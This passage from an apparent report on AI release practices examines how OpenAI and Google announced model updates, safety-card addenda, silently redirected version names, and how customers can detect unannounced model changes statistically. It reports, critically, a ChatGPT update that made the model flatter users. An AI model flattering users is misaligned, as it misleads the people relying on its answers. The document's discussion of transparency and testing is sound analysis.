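The other is by listing the tests. This is the stronger argument because it applies to the whole series of updates. As Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman, the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy. If OpenAI had published its list of tests with each update from August 2024, readers could have compared it with the Model Spec and would have had about eight months to notice that no launch test covered sycophancy.

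Publishing an addendum would have done little to speed up the response in April, because users recognised the flattery over a weekend and few outside experts could have reviewed the document any faster. It would have been more useful afterwards. OpenAI described the restored version as "more balanced" but had published no sycophancy score for either version, so nobody outside the company could tell how much flattery remained.

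Adler warned that training a model against flattery might teach it to avoid only obvious flattery. A simple test would then show an improvement while users still received subtler flattery. Koyejo thought that fully fixing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how developers train models.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI conceded that it hadn't announced the update proactively and that its release notes had said too little. It promised several changes:

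- It would treat invented facts, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was staff's impressions.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks.
- In some cases, volunteers would try a version before its release.
- It would announce changes to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not.
- Announcements of incremental updates would explain known limitations.

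Outsiders can check the last two directly, but for the others they depend on what OpenAI chooses to publish. OpenAI had opened a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page for test results, by 14 May 2025, when it referred readers there for GPT-4.1's results.

The table shows how it handled a selection of later updates.

| Update | Announcement | Safety results |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, about the start of June 2025 | No release note until OpenAI withdrew it on 6 June | None in the note |
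| GPT-5 Instant, 3 October 2025 | Release note | Addendum, 24 days later |
| GPT-5.1, November 2025 | Launch post | Addendum at launch |
| GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | Launch post | Update to the GPT-5 card, same day |
| GPT-5.2 Instant, 10 February 2026 | Release note | None in the note |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, 3 March 2026 | Release note | Card, same day |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, 16 March 2026 | Release note | None in the note |
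| GPT-5.5 Instant, 28 May 2026 | Release note | None in the note |
| ChatGPT's Instant model, 24 June 2026 | API changelog, but no entry in the model release notes | None in the entry |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, 6 August 2026 | Launch post | Separate card for the update, same day |

The o4-mini case came about a month after OpenAI's promises. OpenAI intended the new snapshot to improve the length of the model's answers, the kind of subtle change it had promised to announce. It documented a voice upgrade better the next day, in a note with a section on known limitations, including unexpected changes in pitch and occasional sounds resembling advertisements or background music.

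### The GPT-5 addenda

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress. Its release note said the model now handled such conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking, its slower reasoning model. OpenAI published the evidence on 27 October in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which says the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65–80%.

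This was a clear improvement on how OpenAI handled the GPT-4o updates. OpenAI had changed a model's behaviour without changing its name, and it published a comparison with the version dated 15 August. But people had been using the new version for more than three weeks before OpenAI published the comparison. California's law, which wasn't yet in force, would have required a report by the day of release if the change had counted as substantial.

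OpenAI published an addendum for the GPT-5.1 models on November 12, a day before they reached the API. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) added tests for mental health and emotional reliance to the standard set. These cover some of the harm that the April update might have caused, such as encouraging delusions or an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, but neither directly tests for flattery.

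OpenAI disclosed regressions in GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 Instant did better than the August version of GPT-5 Instant on every test of disallowed content, but slightly worse than the October version on mental health, emotional reliance, violent content and disallowed sexual content. Within six weeks, OpenAI had lost a little of the improvement it had made with the experts' help. A comparison with the August version alone would not have shown this. GPT-5.1 Thinking also did slightly worse than its predecessor on harassment and hateful language, on sexual content, and on self-harm prompts that included images.

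The addendum also contains early results from A/B tests with real users. The standard tests use deliberately difficult conversations, often long ones in which an earlier model has already behaved badly, so they don't measure how common a problem is in ordinary use. The A/B tests can measure this, but only imprecisely, because bad responses are rare. If 1 in 10,000 conversations with the old version contained a bad response, and OpenAI examined 100,000 conversations with each version, it would expect about 10 bad responses from the old version, give or take 3. A new version that was 20% worse would produce about 12, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

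The two kinds of test sometimes gave different results. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than GPT-5 Thinking in the difficult conversations but better with real users, and OpenAI had high statistical confidence in the second result. GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the October version on both tests, though the result with real users was uncertain. OpenAI released both models and promised to investigate further.

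That decision is hard to judge against the promise to let behaviour block a launch, because the addendum doesn't give a score at which OpenAI would have held the model back. A slight regression may well have been acceptable, particularly since the new model still did better than the August version, but readers can't tell how close the regression came to the limit.

OpenAI's next document, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), covers GPT-5.2. Its introduction states that the safety measures are largely the same as those in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards, so a reader who wants a full description of the measures needs all three documents.

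### Release notes without safety results

In 2026 OpenAI usually published a system card for a new version number and only a release note when it changed a model between numbers. For example, when it updated GPT-5.2 Instant in February, OpenAI didn't say in the release note whether the weights had changed. On the same day, it pointed the API alias gpt-5.2-chat-latest to the model then in use in ChatGPT, which suggests that it had released a new model version rather than only edited the system prompt. A customer could infer this only by comparing two lists of changes.

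OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card*, published on 3 March 2026, includes information that a release note can leave out. The company wrote that its safety approach was largely the same as for GPT-5.2 Instant. The card also compares the two models on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 54.1%, 1.3 points lower than its predecessor, and 25.9% on the harder questions, 0.9 points lower.

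These differences are small, but OpenAI also broke the results down by skill. The new model was better at asking for missing information (up 4.4 points) and at expressing uncertainty where nobody could know the answer (up 4.0). It was worse at asking about a patient's circumstances before referring them elsewhere (down 10.1) and less accurate when local healthcare conditions mattered but weren't obvious (down 5.5). A clinic could use this breakdown to decide what to check before switching.

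OpenAI's release note of the same day promised more accurate answers and fewer unnecessary caveats, but mentioned none of these weaknesses. OpenAI had committed to explaining known limitations when it announced incremental updates, but it put these in the card, where most ChatGPT users would never see them.

Thirteen days later, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant and pointed its API alias to the new version, so the card was strictly out of date. The notes for that update and for the GPT-5.5 Instant update in May listed no limitations in the model's answers, perhaps because OpenAI knew of none. An update to reduce teaser-style phrases doesn't need a full card, but OpenAI could easily have added a sentence confirming that it had repeated its mental health and emotional reliance tests.

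The June change was the least visible. In a one-line changelog entry on 24 June, OpenAI told developers using its API that chat-latest, an alias for the Instant model in ChatGPT, pointed to an updated snapshot. It didn't explain what had changed, and its model release notes have no entry between 28 May and 9 July. OpenAI had promised to announce even subtle changes to ChatGPT's models, and the changelog entry hardly meets that promise.

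Some effects of these updates do show up in later system cards, but not separately. In the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI said that its scores for older models came from their latest versions and might differ slightly from the scores published at launch. The figures for GPT-5.3 Instant therefore probably describe the version after the March update. That makes the comparison fair for someone who was already using that version, but it doesn't show whether the March update made anything worse, and small losses can add up unnoticed.

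In the same card, OpenAI usefully improved its method by marking which differences from GPT-5.3 Instant were statistically significant, using a paired McNemar test. The test counts only the prompts on which one version passes and the other fails. Suppose the new version fails 13 prompts that the old one passed, and passes 3 that the old one failed. If the versions were equally safe, each of the 16 differences would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. For a 12 to 4 split, the figure would be about 8%, which researchers wouldn't usually treat as significant. Marking significance makes it harder to dismiss a real regression as noise or to be alarmed by a chance one.

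### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

OpenAI published three documents for GPT-5.6 in six weeks. It released a preview card on 26 June 2026, when only a small group of partners had access, and the full card on 9 July with the general release. On 6 August, it put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT under the same name and published a third document, *GPT-5.6* (2026).

After the August update, two models called GPT-5.6 Sol were in use at the same time. ChatGPT's ordinary chats used the new one, while the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work continued to use the old one. In the document, OpenAI called them the July and August versions. With GPT-4o, the company had left readers to work out which version the card described.

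The August document also explains the test settings and, for the first time, includes tests for users under 18. OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the model that way, and the ability tests at the highest, to find the limit of what the model could do. The approach is sensible, but someone who uses a higher setting can't assume that the safety results apply. OpenAI handled a similar question differently for GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 with more computation. It generally treated GPT-5.5's safety results as strong evidence for Pro, and tested Pro separately where the extra computation could materially change the risk.

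More documents don't necessarily mean more detail. Zvi Mowshowitz, who also reviews Anthropic's cards, called the GPT-5.6 preview card "a light read" by his standards, and complained in his *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI leaves out many things that Anthropic includes.

OpenAI has covered several GPT-6 models in one card. When it released the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, it added an appendix about them to the card for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time. Three days later, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both smaller models worse at understanding images. It advised customers who relied on images to rerun their own evaluations, but didn't say in the changelog entry whether the bug had affected any of its own safety tests.

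OpenAI now publishes safety documents for some updates that would once have received only a release note. *Deployment safety*, its list of these documents, includes an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, a further addendum for a version of GPT-6 Luna dated 29 October, and an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-6 Luna, a small model, was therefore covered by two documents in one month, while GPT-4o was retrained at least six times without any comparable document.

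OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in the API on 18 November, according to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* from Releasebot, a service that collects release notes. Customers can at least tell from the new version number that the results in the GPT-6 Astra card belong to an earlier model. ChatGPT users, however, saw the same name, GPT-4o, before, during and after the April 2025 failure.

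## Naming versions, announcing changes and correcting cards: the Gemini 2.5 Pro case

In ChatGPT, "GPT-4o" referred to every version OpenAI released under that name. In the spring of 2025, developers using Google's Gemini API could choose a more specific name, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, which included the date 25 March. On 6 May, Google began answering requests for that name with a different model. Many developers considered this a broken promise, although Google had never told them that a date in a preview's name meant a fixed version.

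### What Google announced, and when

Google released the model on 25 March 2025 as gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25, an experimental version. On 4 April it added gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, a preview for paying customers, and kept the experimental name for the free tier, according to its release notes for the Gemini API. On 6 May it introduced gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06, listing improvements in coding and in function calling, where the model sends requests to other software. Google also wrote in that day's entry that the March preview name "will automatically point to the new version".

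Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, announced the same thing that day in a blog post, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025). He presented the redirect as a convenience that let customers use the improved model at the same price without doing anything. He mentioned it near the end of a post mostly about building web applications, where it was easy to miss. The blogger Simon Willison had already rushed out an update to his own software to support the new name. He wrote in *6th May 2025* (Willison, 2025) that he would have known the update was unnecessary if he had read to the end.

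Google announced the redirect, but only on the day it took effect, so customers had no chance to compare the two versions before switching. Those who missed the announcement had no reason to think anything had changed.

### Which routes kept the March version

Users complained in a thread on Google's developer forum titled *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*. One contributor posted part of an API response. Responses include a field naming the version that produced them, and in this one it showed the May version, although the program had requested the March one.

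Requests to the free experimental name still went to the old model for a while. In *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a user reported that responses on 7 May still listed exp-03-25. Customers would have expected the opposite, since Google had warned in its earlier terms that an experimental model "can be swapped for another without prior notice". According to the forum thread, Google then paused free access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, citing high demand. Google recorded the experimental name as shut down on 26 June.

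Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, reportedly kept the March version for longer. Contributors to the forum thread sent identical requests to several model names on Vertex, with the random seed fixed and the temperature (a setting for how much the answers vary) at zero. They compared the text, its length and the probabilities the model gave to each word. They reported that the March preview's output was identical to the experimental March model's and completely different from the May version's. The post describes the method but doesn't include the outputs, though other users also said that Vertex was the exception. If they were right, customers using the same model name on two Google services could have reached different models.

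The redirect also confused people who had read Google's later notices. In June, a user wrote in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* (2025) that they had received an email saying the May version would soon end, and asked what would happen to the March version, which they said they were still using. Another user explained that the March version had gone weeks earlier.

Google replied in the main thread after eight days. Its staff thanked the developers and promised to take their feedback about dated models into account, but did not bring back the March version or say what a date in a future name would mean.

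### Whether a date is a promise

The thread's author accepted that Google could change or withdraw previews without notice, but argued that a date in a model's name is pointless unless it identifies one fixed version. OpenAI and Anthropic already used dates in this way. The author asked Google to restore the March model or, failing that, to commit to redirecting only names containing "latest".

Researchers who tested the model under its March name through the Gemini API after 6 May would have published results for the wrong version. According to the thread, the maintainers of Aider, a coding benchmark, had miscalculated the cost of running the March version and could not correct the figure because they could no longer access it.

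A few contributors defended Google. One wrote that the March preview "was never a stable model" and that previews routinely give way to newer ones. Another asked what people had thought "not for production" meant. A redirect also keeps programs running that would otherwise all fail on the same day. But one developer would have preferred the failure, because it would at least have been obvious. Another had asked for the March version, received cut-off answers for a week, and spent hours looking for the fault in their own code.

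Google's preview label was fair warning that the model might be withdrawn at short notice, but not that requests for the old dated version would go to a different model. Google could have returned an error that named the new model, and offered automatic switching to customers who wanted it.

### Whether the May version was worse

Most contributors thought the May version was worse. They reported more invented facts, weaker instruction-following and much slower answers. One said requests that used to take 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. Another wrote that the model was turning away rape victims, but gave no details that others could check. These reports came from people who had come to a complaints thread, though one user there found that the writing had improved. Settings explain some of the problems. One developer fixed a broken application by raising the output length limit,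 and another found that the May version did much better on a coding test at a lower temperature.

Google's measurements support a milder version of the complaint. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, compares the two versions on twelve benchmark scores, counting the two methods of scoring Aider as one. The May version did better on two, both for coding, and worse on the other ten. The table shows six of the twelve.

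| Test | March version | May version |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code (LiveCodeBench) | 70.4% | 75.6% |
| Editing code (Aider Polyglot, whole files) | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| Understanding images (Vibe-Eval) | 69.4% | 65.6% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 52.9% | 50.8% |
| Finding details in long texts (MRCR, 128,000 tokens) | 94.5% | 93.0% |

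None of the ten falls exceeded four percentage points, and any one of them could be noise, but together they are harder to dismiss. If the two versions were equally good, each score would be as likely to rise as to fall, and ten or more of the twelve would fall only about 2% of the time (79 of the 4,096 possible combinations). The tests overlap somewhat, so the true probability is higher, but the most natural reading is still a small general decline in exchange for better coding.

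In the card, Google described the two versions as similar across a range of abilities, with a significant improvement in code, which is a defensible summary of the table. But Kilpatrick's announcement covered only improvements, and he told customers they did not need to do anything to get them. A company using the model to read images would have had good reason to test the new version first. According to *Google releases updated Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kilpatrick said a month later that the next version "closes [the] gap on 03-25 regressions", so Google accepted that there had been regressions.

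### From the May preview to the stable release

Google released another preview, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-06-05, on 5 June. This time its staff gave developers notice, in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice* (2025), that the May version would end on 19 June, and asked them to report any problems. Many did, and several now wanted to keep the May version, which they found more thorough or faster than its successor. One team said it would have to repeat tests costing thousands of dollars. Others asked for another month.

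Google postponed the change by only a week. The stable model, gemini-2.5-pro, came out on 17 June, and on 26 June Google redirected both the March and May preview names to it. Google had said that the June preview would become the stable version, so customers requesting the March model were probably getting the June one. Google's release notes record no earlier redirect to the June preview. One user of the code editor Cursor did see the June version listed as running under the experimental March name (*Incorrect gemini-2.5-pro-exp-3-25 model listed or running*), but Cursor may have made that switch itself.

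| Period | What answered requests for gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 in the Gemini API |
|---|---|
| 4 April to 6 May 2025 | The March version |
| 6 May to 26 June 2025 | The May preview |
| 26 June to 2 December 2025 | The stable gemini-2.5-pro |
| From 2 December 2025 | Nothing, under the shutdown Google announced on 4 November |

The announced redirect still surprised some people. A paying customer noticed that answers from the May version had become worse and more like those of the stable model, and asked whether Google had silently switched models. A reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?* confirmed the redirect and pointed to the change log.

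### The cards for the March and May versions

Google released the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that critics thought this broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the experimental release and 12 days after it began charging for the preview. Kahn and Nolan (2025) quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager" and "worrisome".

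The April edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) identifies the model tested, gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25, which OpenAI's GPT-4o card did not do. But it gives no results for severe risks. Google said it had run tests under its Frontier Safety Framework and promised a report on dangerous abilities "soon".

The card of 9 May contains those results. They show that the March version had reached Google's alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks, which readers could not have learned from the April card. Google sets alert thresholds well below the abilities it considers dangerous, so that a model reaching one gives early warning. It judged that the March version remained below the dangerous level, and planned to test models more often and speed up its protective measures.

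For the May version, Google repeated only part of the cybersecurity testing. The model solved 22 of 48 challenges, compared with 21 for the March version. Google entered "N/A" in the columns for weapons, AI research and deception, and relied on the March results. It reasoned that because the March model had not reached the alert thresholds in those areas, a model developed before the next regular round of tests was unlikely to reach the dangerous levels. Google also repeated its independent internal check for child safety, but reported no such check for its other content policies. This is a reasonable plan for a modest update, and Google deserves credit for disclosing the gaps.

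The automated safety scores show why an updated card needs new test results for the old version. The figures below are percentage-point changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the three kinds of violation, a larger fall is better.

| Measure | March version, in the April card | March version, in the May card | May version, in the May card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in text | −3.6 | −7.0 | −8.6 |
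| Violations across several languages | −2.1 | −2.14 | −1.87 |
| Violations in answers about images | −4.2 | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| Following instructions while staying safe | +12.6 | +4.3 | +10.9 |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +5.7 | +7.9 |

Image safety improved between the March and May versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, from −0.8 to −2.8 on the same tests. The April card had given the March version −4.2, so a reader who compared that card with only the new model's results would conclude that image safety had got worse. Google had revised its tests in between. It warned readers that the new figures weren't comparable with earlier cards and ran the March version again for comparison. The only decline between March and May, in the multilingual test, is small and still counts as an improvement on Gemini 1.5 Pro, so Google's text doesn't mention it.

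Google handled the names less well. In April, "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" meant the March model. In a footnote to the May card, Google renamed that model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and gave the preview name to the May version. Anyone who had cited the card in April now appeared to be citing results for another model. Google also missed some of the old labels. The column of severe-risk results for the March version still has the name "2.5 Pro Preview" in its text on weapons.

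The April and May editions of the card have the same file name, and Google appears to have replaced the first with the second. A copy of the April edition survives on an outside website. Without it, it would be hard to find the original safety scores or the March version's score of 92.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics test, which Google dropped from the May card. In June, around the time of the stable release, Google published a fuller technical report of about 70 pages on the Gemini 2.5 family.

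### Google's redirects in 2026

Google has since stopped putting dates in the names of its main Gemini models, which avoids the false promise but gives customers less information. It has also kept redirecting old names. On 26 February 2026, a week after releasing Gemini 3.1 Pro, it announced that gemini-3-pro-preview would shut down on 9 March. On that day it pointed the name to the 3.1 version. The 11 days' notice was shorter than the two weeks that Google now promises for previews. The redirect also didn't match an earlier edition of Google's *Gemini deprecations*, which defined a shut-down model as one that is "completely turned off", with its name no longer available.

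In October, Google also began redirecting requests for stable models, on the same day it announced the change in its release notes. Requests for gemini-3.7-flash went to gemini-3.8-flash, and requests for gemini-3.5-flash went to gemini-3.6-flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been generally available for eight weeks, and Google had advertised an introductory price for it that would last until the end of the year. Google's models page had used Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example of a stable name, the kind Google recommends for most finished applications.

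Google phased out Gemini 2.5 Pro itself more slowly, but the process was still confusing. Google Cloud had listed the model's retirement as "not before" 16 October 2026. Before that date, Google limited the model to people who had already used it, and a developer complained in *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"* that this contradicted the official schedule. Google replied that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and that it needed the capacity. Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 November, and since 1 December requests for the model have gone to gemini-3.8-flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

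That redirect moves customers from Google's Pro line to its Flash line, with different prices and several changes that can break older programs. Google listed these changes four weeks ahead. The next redirect is due on 15 December, two months after Argon came out, when requests for gemini-4-argon will go to gemini-4-carbon. Google has warned customers that Carbon may think for longer and so cost more per request. The notice doesn't compare the two models' safety results, though a customer who approved Argon based on its results will be using a model those results don't cover.

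Google usually gives more notice than it did in May 2025, and it always names the replacement. But customers who want a fixed version are worse off in one respect, because a request to a stable name is no longer guaranteed to return an error once the model behind that name is gone.

### What the providers' names promise

The three companies' terms differ mainly in how firmly they tie a name to one set of weights.

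| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names meant to stay fixed | Dated snapshots, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Snapshots, whose weights Anthropic promises to keep constant | Stable names, which "usually don't change" |
| Names meant to move | Aliases such as chat-latest | Aliases such as claude-sonnet-4-5, typically within a week of a new snapshot | "Latest" names, with two weeks' notice by email |
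| Notice before a version ends | At least six months for generally available models, with exceptions for safety and compliance | Not compared here | At least two weeks for previews |
| What to watch for | The last GPT-4o snapshots got three months' notice | Filters and request routing can change, and an alias can look like a snapshot | Google may redirect a stable name to a newer model |

Anthropic makes the clearest promise about weights. OpenAI has the longest general notice period but hasn't always kept to it. Google says only "usually", which leaves it free to do what it did in October. A customer who needs a fixed Gemini model may do better on Google Cloud, which lists retirement dates and where requests for a retired model typically fail.

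### How to announce a change

A developer should give every new set of weights its own name, such as a date or a number, and never reuse that name for different weights. Customers who always want the newest version can use an alias, which should contain a word such as "latest" so that nobody mistakes it for a fixed version.

The usual objection to keeping old versions available is cost, because each one occupies expensive computers. Google gave capacity as its reason for limiting access to the 2.5 models. A developer can't keep every version forever, but it can publish an end date on the day of release and run both the old and new versions until then. Judging by the reactions in June 2025, two weeks is too short for customers who test thoroughly. A month for previews and six months for finished models would be more reasonable. If a version turns out to be dangerous, the developer should withdraw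 it at once and explain why.

Retirement also needs more than one date. Gemini 2.5 Pro closed to new customers, disappeared from Google's testing site and stopped responding to requests made under its name at different times, and for part of that period Google was still telling people it wasn't deprecated. A notice should give the dates when new customers lose access, support ends and requests begin to fail. After the last date, requests to the old name should return an error unless the customer has already chosen a replacement.

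Every response should name the exact version that produced it, even if the request used an alias. The field in Gemini's responses let developers prove the May redirect within a day or so. The field is most useful when software checks it automatically, because a program that requests one version and receives another can then stop, or at least alert someone. Customers still have to trust the provider to fill in the field correctly, which is why the developers testing Vertex compared the outputs as well.

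The release note should give the date, the model's old and new names, whether the weights changed, any known regressions and where to find the safety results. Google's entry for 6 May had the date and both names. If it had added "slightly worse at mathematics and image understanding; see the card", many developers would have known what to test.

### Correcting a published card

A developer may revise a card because it has found an error, finished a late test or released a new version. In each case, readers who relied on the old text need to know what changed. Google did several things right in its card of 9 May. It put a new date on the front, named both versions, explained the new labels in a footnote and said that the tests had changed. It even noted in another footnote that it had reordered a table. But it didn't list the figures that had changed, and it removed the earlier edition.

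Anthropic's Claude 3 card handles later versions more safely. It leaves the original results in place and lists the later addenda by date on the front page. This works well for a new version of a model, but if the card itself contains a wrong figure, the developer should correct it in place so that nobody copies the error. The developer should also record the old figure, the new figure, the date and the reason in a changelog. The EU Code requires this kind of changelog in the confidential reports that go to regulators, and the public should have one too.

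Three further habits would prevent most of the problems in the Gemini cards:

- Keep every earlier edition online at its own permanent address, with a notice at the top pointing to the current one.
- Never transfer a label from one model to another. If "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" has become ambiguous, retire it.
- When a test changes, say so beside the result and keep the old score, marked as coming from the old test.

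Release notes need the same care, because people use them to work out which model was running on a given day. Google edits its entries after publication. One copy of the entry for 3 September 2026 announces the music model Lyria 3.5 "in public preview", while a later copy describes it as generally available and doesn't mark the correction. The entry for 5 June 2025 gives 26 June as the date of the redirect, but Google was telling developers that week that the May preview would end on 19 June, so that entry was probably changed too. Both edits may have made the notes more accurate, but readers can no longer tell what Google originally announced.

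### A version record for Heron 2

A developer can put most of this on one page and publish it with each new version. The record below is for the August version of Heron 2, which its developer retrained to be friendlier and to refuse fewer harmless requests. The model and all the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact name | heron-2-2026-08-04 |
| Previous version | heron-2-2026-03-10 |
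| Released | 4 August 2026 |
| What changed | New weights from further post-training. Same base model, tools, system prompt and safety filters |
| Alias | heron-2-latest moves to this version on 25 August 2026. Customers received notice by email on 4 August |
| End of the previous version | Closed to new customers on 4 November 2026. Requests return an error from 4 February 2027, with no automatic redirect |
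| Version field | Every response gives the exact name, including responses to requests for heron-2-latest |
| Safety document | Addendum 1 to the Heron 2 card, published on 4 August 2026 |
| Tests repeated on the released weights | Harmful requests, wrong refusals, flattery, honesty, public jailbreaks, and short automated tests for biology and hacking |
| Tests not repeated | Expert red-teaming and trials with human participants, because the short tests showed no gain in dangerous abilities. Next full assessment due by 10 September 2026 |
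| Improvement | Refused 12 of 500 harmless requests, down from 31 |
| Regression | Agreed with a user's false statement in 41 of 500 conversations, up from 22. Unlikely to be chance. Customers giving medical or legal advice should test before switching |
| Corrections | 11 August 2026: wrong refusals in Hindi corrected from 2% to 6%, because the first count left out a batch of prompts. The original addendum remains online as version 1.0 |

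## Detecting an unannounced model change from outside

The version record for Heron 2 is useful only if the developer publishes it. If the developer changes the model without announcing it, a customer with only API access has to check whether it is still the model described in the card by sending prompts and comparing the answers with ones saved earlier. The customer can't inspect the weights, the system prompt or the servers.

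Comparing one answer from each date proves little, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random and may answer the same question differently even when the model hasn't changed. The customer needs enough answers from both dates to see whether the overall pattern has changed.

### The 2023 ChatGPT study and its critics

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known early comparison of this kind. OpenAI then offered March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the researchers knew the versions differed and wanted to find out how much. They gave each version the same questions at a low temperature to limit random variation. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4.

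| Task | Questions | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime from composite numbers (correct) | 1,000 | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting "happy numbers", defined by a rule about digits (correct) | 500 | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Sensitive questions (answered directly) | 100 | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| The same questions with a jailbreak (answered directly) | 100 | 78.0% | 31.0% |
| Programming problems (code ran and passed as written) | 50 | 52.0% | 10.0% |
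| US medical licensing questions (correct) | 340 | 86.6% | 82.1% |

GPT-3.5 went the other way on prime numbers, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The researchers also checked how much of the difference was due to chance. GPT-3.5 changed its answer to 27% of the questions in an opinion survey between March and June. When they ran each version twice, the March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of the questions, and the June version's on 7.0%. Random variation could therefore explain only a small part of the change. This check is worth including in any comparison of two versions, and it takes one extra round of questions.

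The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of capability that many readers took it to prove. A model can have an ability without displaying it in response to a particular prompt, and fine-tuning easily changes what it displays. The study's first edition had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version was doing the arithmetic.

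Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to the test, and the table gives the revised results. Accuracy still falls sharply, but this doesn't refute the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with a factor below 30, while the revised test drew on all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, about two thirds of which are even or end in 5. A program that called a number composite if it was even or ended in 5, and prime otherwise, would score about 84%, the same as the March version. The score therefore doesn't establish whether GPT-4 did more than look at the last digit.

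The critics were also right about the code. The June version had started putting formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running as written. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for the March version.

A company that fed GPT-4's output straight into its own software would still have seen most of it fail in June. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this, and wrote that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of ability. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports that OpenAI conceded in July that GPT-4 might do worse on some tasks, although most measures had improved. Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 had declined, but thought the lack of release notes might matter more, since nobody can build dependable software on a model that changes without explanation.

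### Rerunning a fixed set of prompts

The simplest way to watch for changes is to repeat Chen and colleagues' method on a schedule. The customer picks a set of prompts, stores the answers, and sends the same prompts with the same settings every week or month. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a system of this type that uses one set of prompts for all models, so that the record continues after a change. A customer can choose prompts that matter to its own work. A clinic that includes questions about drug doses, for example, can see whether those answers in particular have changed.

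The number of prompts depends on how small a change the customer wants to catch. Two probabilities have to be fixed first. The significance level is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the power is the chance of noticing a real change of a given size. For two percentages, the usual approximation for the number of prompts per version is

n = (a + b)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

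Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new rates, a is 1.96 for a significance level of 5%, and b is 0.84 for a power of 80%.

For the fall in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correct refusals from 96.4% to 89.2%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0347 + 0.0963) ÷ 0.072², or about 200 prompts per version. For the rise in harmless responses from 97.27% to 98.76% between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, it gives 7.84 × (0.0266 + 0.0122) ÷ 0.0149², or about 1,370. The second difference is roughly a fifth the size of the first, and because the formula divides by the square of the difference, the number of prompts needed rises quickly as the change gets smaller.

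The prompts have to be independent. Asking 20 questions ten times each doesn't count as 200 prompts, because the model may respond unusually to one of the 20. A customer who sends the same prompts to both versions and compares the answers pair by pair, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5 Instant, often needs fewer prompts than the formula gives.

Repeated checks need a stricter threshold. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, twelve independent monthly checks have a 46% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95¹²), and hourly checks would produce about 438 a year. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of checks. For twelve checks, the level falls to about 0.4%, a rises to about 2.87, and the two examples need about 350 and 2,400 prompts instead of 200 and 1,370. Keeping the 5% level and running a fresh set of prompts after each alarm may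 take fewer prompts. If the model hasn't changed, two independent checks will both give a false alarm only once in 400 times.

Few people monitor models like this, mainly because of the cost. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that a project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day.

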